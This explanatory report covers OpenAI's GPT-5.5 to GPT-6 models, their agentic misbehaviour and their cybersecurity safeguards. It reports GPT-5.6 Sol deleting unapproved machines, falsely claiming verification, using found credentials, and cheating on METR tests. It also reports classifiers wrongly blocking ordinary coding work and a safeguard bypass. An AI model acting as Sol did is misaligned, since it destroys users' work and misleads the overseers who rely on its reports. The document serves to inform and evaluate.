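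Russell's view and the 86% figure can both be right, because a bank can give the model documents to work from, while a recall test depends on what the model has learned. GPT-5.5 may be accurate when it has documents that contain the answer and still guess too readily without them.

In a coding session, GPT-5.5 can look up most facts in the project, and running the tests will often expose an invented function name. But it can't look up what the user meant, and if the habit of guessing extends to unclear requests, it will sometimes pick an interpretation when it should ask, though AA-Omniscience doesn't test that.

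### GPT-5.6 goes further beyond what users ask

OpenAI repeated the replay test before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and found that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended. This was also true of severity 3 actions, which a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI saw increases of a similar size when its staff began using the model, but described the overall rates as low.

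It published summaries of three incidents:

- A user had approved the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be gone.
- Sol updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it had not. Its script had simply inserted the expected answer.
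- A job couldn't read its files in the cloud. Sol searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorised this.

In all three cases, Sol kept going when it should have stopped to ask or admitted failure. OpenAI suspects Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts is partly responsible. It also believes the model interprets instructions too permissively and treats anything the user hasn't clearly forbidden as allowed.

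But in simulated ChatGPT conversations, Sol misrepresented whether it had completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. It scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on the test of whether models avoid overwriting data, but OpenAI had stopped relying on the extra cautionary prompting. The two models were level on a combined score for finishing the task without overwriting anything.

METR (2026) found that the same kind of behaviour made Sol's time horizon almost impossible to measure. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to work out what the hidden tests contained. Sol's estimated time horizon is about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) if METR counts such attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any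 other public model it had tested in its standard harness. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post before publication, which makes such an unflattering result more credible.

OpenAI's advice to users also changed. In April, it invited them to give GPT-5.5 "a messy, multi-part task" and trust it to handle the rest. In July, it advised people using GPT-5.6 as a coding agent to supervise its work, particularly on long jobs. It also warned that the unwanted behaviour can be more pronounced when the model's standing instructions stress persistence, so telling an agent never to give up may make it more likely to do something the user would have refused.

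## What did the merger mean for safeguards against misuse?

Finding a security flaw in a program takes much the same skill as finding any other bug, so a better coding model is usually also a better hacking tool. When OpenAI stopped training separate Codex models, hacking abilities that it had first treated as dangerous in GPT-5.3-Codex became part of ChatGPT's general-purpose model. OpenAI could no longer contain the risk by restricting a product for programmers, so it had to filter individual requests and check who was making them. The filters sometimes caught ordinary coding work.

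The merger is only partly responsible. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex scored almost the same on hacking challenges, so the main model would probably have reached this point soon anyway.

### What a High rating requires

The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, has two relevant levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) defines a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking. It might do this by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for useful flaws and ways to exploit them. A model is Critical if it could attack well-defended targets in new ways, given only a general goal, or find and exploit unknown flaws in many important systems without human help.

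OpenAI can still release a High model, but it must first put sufficient safeguards in place. OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient, with advice from outside testers.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In these challenges, a model has to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI then began planning as if every new model might reach the High level of cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex, released in December, fell short of that level.

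### From a coding model to everyday ChatGPT

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity, and the first it had trained directly to find software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could carry out an attack from start to finish, and called its approach precautionary. OpenAI sent some risky-looking requests to the less capable GPT-5.2 instead. Paying ChatGPT users could use GPT-5.3-Codex straight away, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back full API access, which would have let customers automate the model's use on a large scale.

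A month later, OpenAI gave the same rating to its main model, GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes it as the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. This time OpenAI released the model in the API on the same day as elsewhere.

In April, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, but below Critical, in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast model for everyday conversations, received the same ratings on 5 May, becoming the first Instant model rated High in either area. A specialist coding model had received the High cybersecurity rating exactly three months earlier. OpenAI based Instant's cybersecurity rating on tests at xhigh effort, although ChatGPT runs the model at low effort.

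The biology and chemistry rating has less to do with the merger, because it concerns scientific knowledge. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, found that a late pre-release version of GPT-5.5 exceeded all of the nonprofit's human expert scores on knowledge tests. SecureBio also found that this version had stronger guardrails than OpenAI's previous leading model.

### How good is GPT-5.5 at hacking?

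OpenAI reports modest gains for GPT-5.5 over GPT-5.4 on two cybersecurity tests. The score rose from 83.7% to 88.1% on a private set of hard capture-the-flag challenges, and from 79.0% to 81.8% on CyberGym, which is based on known flaws in real software. OpenAI gave no GPT-5.3-Codex score for either test.

The system card compares GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on 15 simulated networks, where the model has to plan and carry out a complete attack. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12, GPT-5.4 passed 11 and GPT-5.5 passed 14. A model passes if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so these results don't show how reliably it can carry out the attacks.

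Outside testers also found an improvement, though they disagreed about its size. The UK government's AI Security Institute has a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts, and neither earlier model ever did. The institute cautioned that the simulation lacks many of a real network's defences. Experts at its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tried GPT-5.5 themselves and saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex.

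OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.5 was below the Critical level by having it search for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including web browsers. The model worked for days and found credible leads, but never turned one into a complete working attack. It was weakest at judging which leads deserved more effort. OpenAI's conclusion that the model was below Critical seems reasonable, although a test like this can only show that the model failed with the tools and computing power it had.

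### Stricter filters

OpenAI trains GPT-5.5 to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as help with stealing passwords. It also runs a separate monitoring system:

1. A fast classifier, which sorts text into categories, checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity.
2. If it does, a second model assesses the reply and blocks it if the risk is too high.
3. If an account sets off enough warnings, OpenAI may review it, restrict it or ban it.

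Safeguarding against misuse is difficult because the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might write this before fixing a product, and a criminal might write it about someone else's code.

OpenAI tightened the filters for GPT-5.5. They now blocked users without special access from running large automated searches for vulnerabilities or combining several flaws into one attack. OpenAI warned that some users might find the stricter filters "annoying initially".

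GPT-5.5's behaviour gave OpenAI some reason to rely on filters. On difficult requests drawn from real use, the model followed OpenAI's cybersecurity policy 92.8% of the time, compared with 96.4% for GPT-5.4 and 95.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex. On artificial requests, all three scored about 97%. Filters can correct a model's mistake only when it helps with a request it should have refused. The tests also included legitimate requests, and OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 made that mistake more often than it wrongly refused.

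Before launch, the UK institute found a way past the safeguards, and OpenAI made changes in response. The institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every serious bypass that outside experts had found in separate tests.

OpenAI could have avoided some of these problems by keeping the model from the public. It justifies broad access by arguing that defenders need time to repair their software before attackers get equally good tools. In July, OpenAI added that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. That supports releasing the model, but the company acknowledged that this advantage might shrink as models improve.

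### Verified access for security work

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. People who do security work get fewer refusals under the programme once OpenAI has verified their identity. Individuals submit a photo of a government ID (Willison, 2026), and companies apply through their OpenAI representative (SecureWorld, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program*, 2026). In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

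By May there were three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out:

| Access | Safeguards | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | General use, including ordinary programming |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Fewer refusals for verified defenders | Reviewing code for flaws, analysing malicious software, checking fixes |
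| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Most permissive, with stricter checks on users | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's own defences |

OpenAI illustrates the difference with a request to demonstrate a publicly known flaw, as a security team might do to check that its fix works. An ordinary user may see a notice that the system has flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk, suggesting they rephrase the request or apply for access. Or the model may decline and offer safer help, such as checking for affected versions of the software. A verified user gets the demonstration, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber goes on to try it against a live system.

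Under Trusted Access, OpenAI still blocks activities such as stealing credentials or attacking other people's systems. Even a programmer who only occasionally needs to test a repair has to hand over an identity document to get fewer refusals.

### Why the API came a day later

OpenAI said it delayed the API release until 24 April because the API needed different safeguards. When a company builds GPT-5.5 into its own app, OpenAI deals with the company's account and may know nothing about the person using the app.

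OpenAI described safeguards against misuse in an update to the system card on the day of the API release. Companies can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the company's other users. OpenAI was also arranging for customers with a lot of coding or security traffic to keep the most worrying flagged content for investigation, or to share information about threats.

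These rules can affect people who have done nothing suspicious. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Cybersecurity checks*, says that if a company doesn't supply identifiers, the whole organisation may temporarily lose access when its traffic sets off too many warnings. For customers whose data it has agreed not to store, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes in the middle of a reply.

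### False alarms in ordinary coding

On 12 February, a paying Codex user noticed that the agent had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. The resulting thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), shows the switch but not which request caused it. A user on OpenAI's own forum complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity". OpenAI planned to add notices to Codex telling users when it had rerouted them.

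In April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collected bug reports from GitHub about false alarms. One user had been tidying up a program's interface, another was preparing a machine-learning model for a competition, and a third was working on a video downloader with cookies from their own browser. OpenAI replied to the first report, saying it would help tune the classifier. Vaughan adds that code for logins, network connections and security tests often sets off the filters. Vaughan (2026) was still writing about false alarms in July.

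According to Vaughan, Codex also rerouted flagged requests from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.2. A GPT-5.5 user flagged by mistake would temporarily be using a model that scores about 20 points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0, by OpenAI's figures. That drop is far larger than GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Nobody has published the share of harmless coding requests that the filters stop. Vaughan refers to dozens of reports, but these can't give a rate because most users never file one, and those who do may misjudge why the system flagged them. OpenAI expects its API checks to affect only a small part of traffic, but acknowledges that they sometimes flag legitimate work. Security professionals seem to have had more trouble. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many faced high refusal rates from several companies' leading models, so the problem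 wasn't unique to OpenAI or its merger.

### The Cyber models

On 14 April, less than six weeks after the merger, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced a new specialist model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. It was a version of GPT-5.4 with further training for security work and fewer restrictions. It could examine a finished program for flaws or malicious behaviour without the source code.

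Its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing fewer requests. OpenAI had trained the Codex models to be better programmers, but it did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. Keeping it separate let OpenAI loosen restrictions for a small group without changing the model everyone else used.

In August, OpenAI added GPT-5.6-Cyber and divided access into two tiers under Daybreak, its programme for defenders. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, provides the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual outer layer of cybersecurity filters. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber for more advanced work.

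GPT-6 Astra, a general model, was nevertheless the first to reach Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them, if it has the right tools and access. Axios reported that OpenAI had delayed the model after discovering this. OpenAI released it broadly on 3 September with stronger protections, including greater resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards. OpenAI also trained Astra to be more cautious with users its systems had flagged as high-risk.

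GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, also with a Critical rating. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber*, reported that OpenAI restricts it to authorised security researchers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as a major advance in finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and says the company trained it to stay within the limits researchers set. OpenAI was again offering a specialist model because of its abilities, this time for security work rather than programming.
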